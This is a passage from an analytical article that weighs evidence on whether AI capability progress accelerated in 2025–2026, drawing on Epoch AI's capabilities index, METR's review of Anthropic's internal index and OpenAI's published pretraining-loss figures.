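Each rate comes from only two models, and the early ones have wide intervals. Even so, a frontier trend can clearly speed up because one developer overtakes the others. To tell whether the whole field has sped up, analysts must fit a separate line for each major developer, which requires testing several models from each.

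A changed mix of benchmarks could also have caused part of the break. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 17 came out in October 2024 or later, just as reasoning models were taking over. METR's time horizons are some evidence against this explanation, because METR uses largely the same tasks for old and new models and still finds a speed-up. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up. The case for a real acceleration is therefore strong in programming and mathematics but much weaker elsewhere.

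Part of the speed-up also comes from more effort per test, which is hard to separate from better training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to make good use of long reasoning. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months. The ECI uses each model's best effort setting, so it includes the whole gain. A second index limited to results below a fixed cost per task would show how much of the speed-up remains without higher spending.

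Frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because they give a developer more chances to set a record. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in a value for every day between releases, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend of 2026

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that time, GPT-6 Astra held the record with 169. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, which was above the earlier trend.

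Fable 5.2 came out 68 days after GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the record would have risen by 2.6 points in that time, but it rose by 5. The extra 2.4 points are less than the typical distance of a record-setting model from the trend line, so this step alone is weak evidence of a speed-up. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later, which strengthens the evidence because two developers are less likely than one to beat the trend by chance.

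The past year as a whole is more suggestive of a speed-up. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154 in November 2025, so the record rose by about 20 points in a year instead of 14. But the two values come from different versions of the index, and Epoch AI would have to refit all the models together to confirm the difference.

### Anthropic's internal index

AI companies have much denser records than outsiders because they can test every version of a model during development, without waiting for a release. Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which it describes in the system card (technical document) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary on the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic's scores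 are not directly comparable to the public ECI.

A weak link of this kind doesn't necessarily make the measurement of a speed-up unreliable, because changing the zero point and units doesn't change the ratio of the two slopes. But the ratio becomes unreliable if older models were tested mostly on public benchmarks and newer ones mostly on internal benchmarks, because the link then affects the two slopes differently.

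METR studied Anthropic's records from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

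When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A third possible explanation, which follows from nostalgebraist's argument, is that most other developers had already sped up in 2024, so adding their models raised the old slope and lowered the ratio. On this view, Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later.

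Unreleased models made an important difference to METR's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models perform too well to fit that pattern. A jump may still account for part of the gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a 1.63-fold increase in slope also fits quite well.

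METR's faster line rises by about 29 points a year on Anthropic's scale. If the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the old one, the rise would be about 25 points a year. After six months, the predictions from the two accounts differ by only 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise even with good internal data.

Benchmark scores also can't show why progress sped up. METR had records of training compute, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The faster AECI trend begins then, so the ratio of 1.9 doesn't by itself measure how much AI is helping.

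Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing, but outsiders cannot rerun the internal benchmarks, look for faulty questions, or judge whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

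How soon outsiders can detect a speed-up can depend on what a company publishes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

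### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of internal record in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on a new text with *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, contains the same information.

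Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It has no pass mark, scaffold or effort setting, and every token of the text contributes to the result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

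OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these results for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. At these rates, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the nearly four years before it.

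The ratio is large partly because progress before 2026 was very slow. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and combined two years of ordinary research in one model, known as Spud, around March 2026. Larger training runs followed quickly because the computing power was already available. If this is right, a good part of the break is delayed progress, and we shouldn't expect the new pace to last. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

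Loss and benchmark scores also show speed-ups at different times. The ECI has a clear break in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. Loss doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning, so none of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 appears in it. In 2026 the loss has a sharp break, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, has a matching one. Fable 5.2's high score doesn't change this much, since one or two models above the trend line are not yet a new trend.

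METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. It hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, so a model with a much better loss may not have an equally large advantage on benchmarks where all models can reason at length. Running OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 with a range of output limits could test this. If METR is right, the newer models' advantage should be largest under the tightest limits.

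OpenAI took a commercial risk in publishing the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Outsiders can't reproduce the figures, because OpenAI has released neither the code sample nor most of the pretrained models. They also can't tell whether newer models were trained on more data resembling the sample, which would lower their loss on the sample without an equal gain on other text.

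Several developers could make their records more useful by measuring loss on the same new text. They would need to report loss per character, because models split text into tokens of different sizes. If loss began falling faster at all of these developers in early 2026, gw's explanation would look much weaker, since it relies on problems specific to OpenAI.
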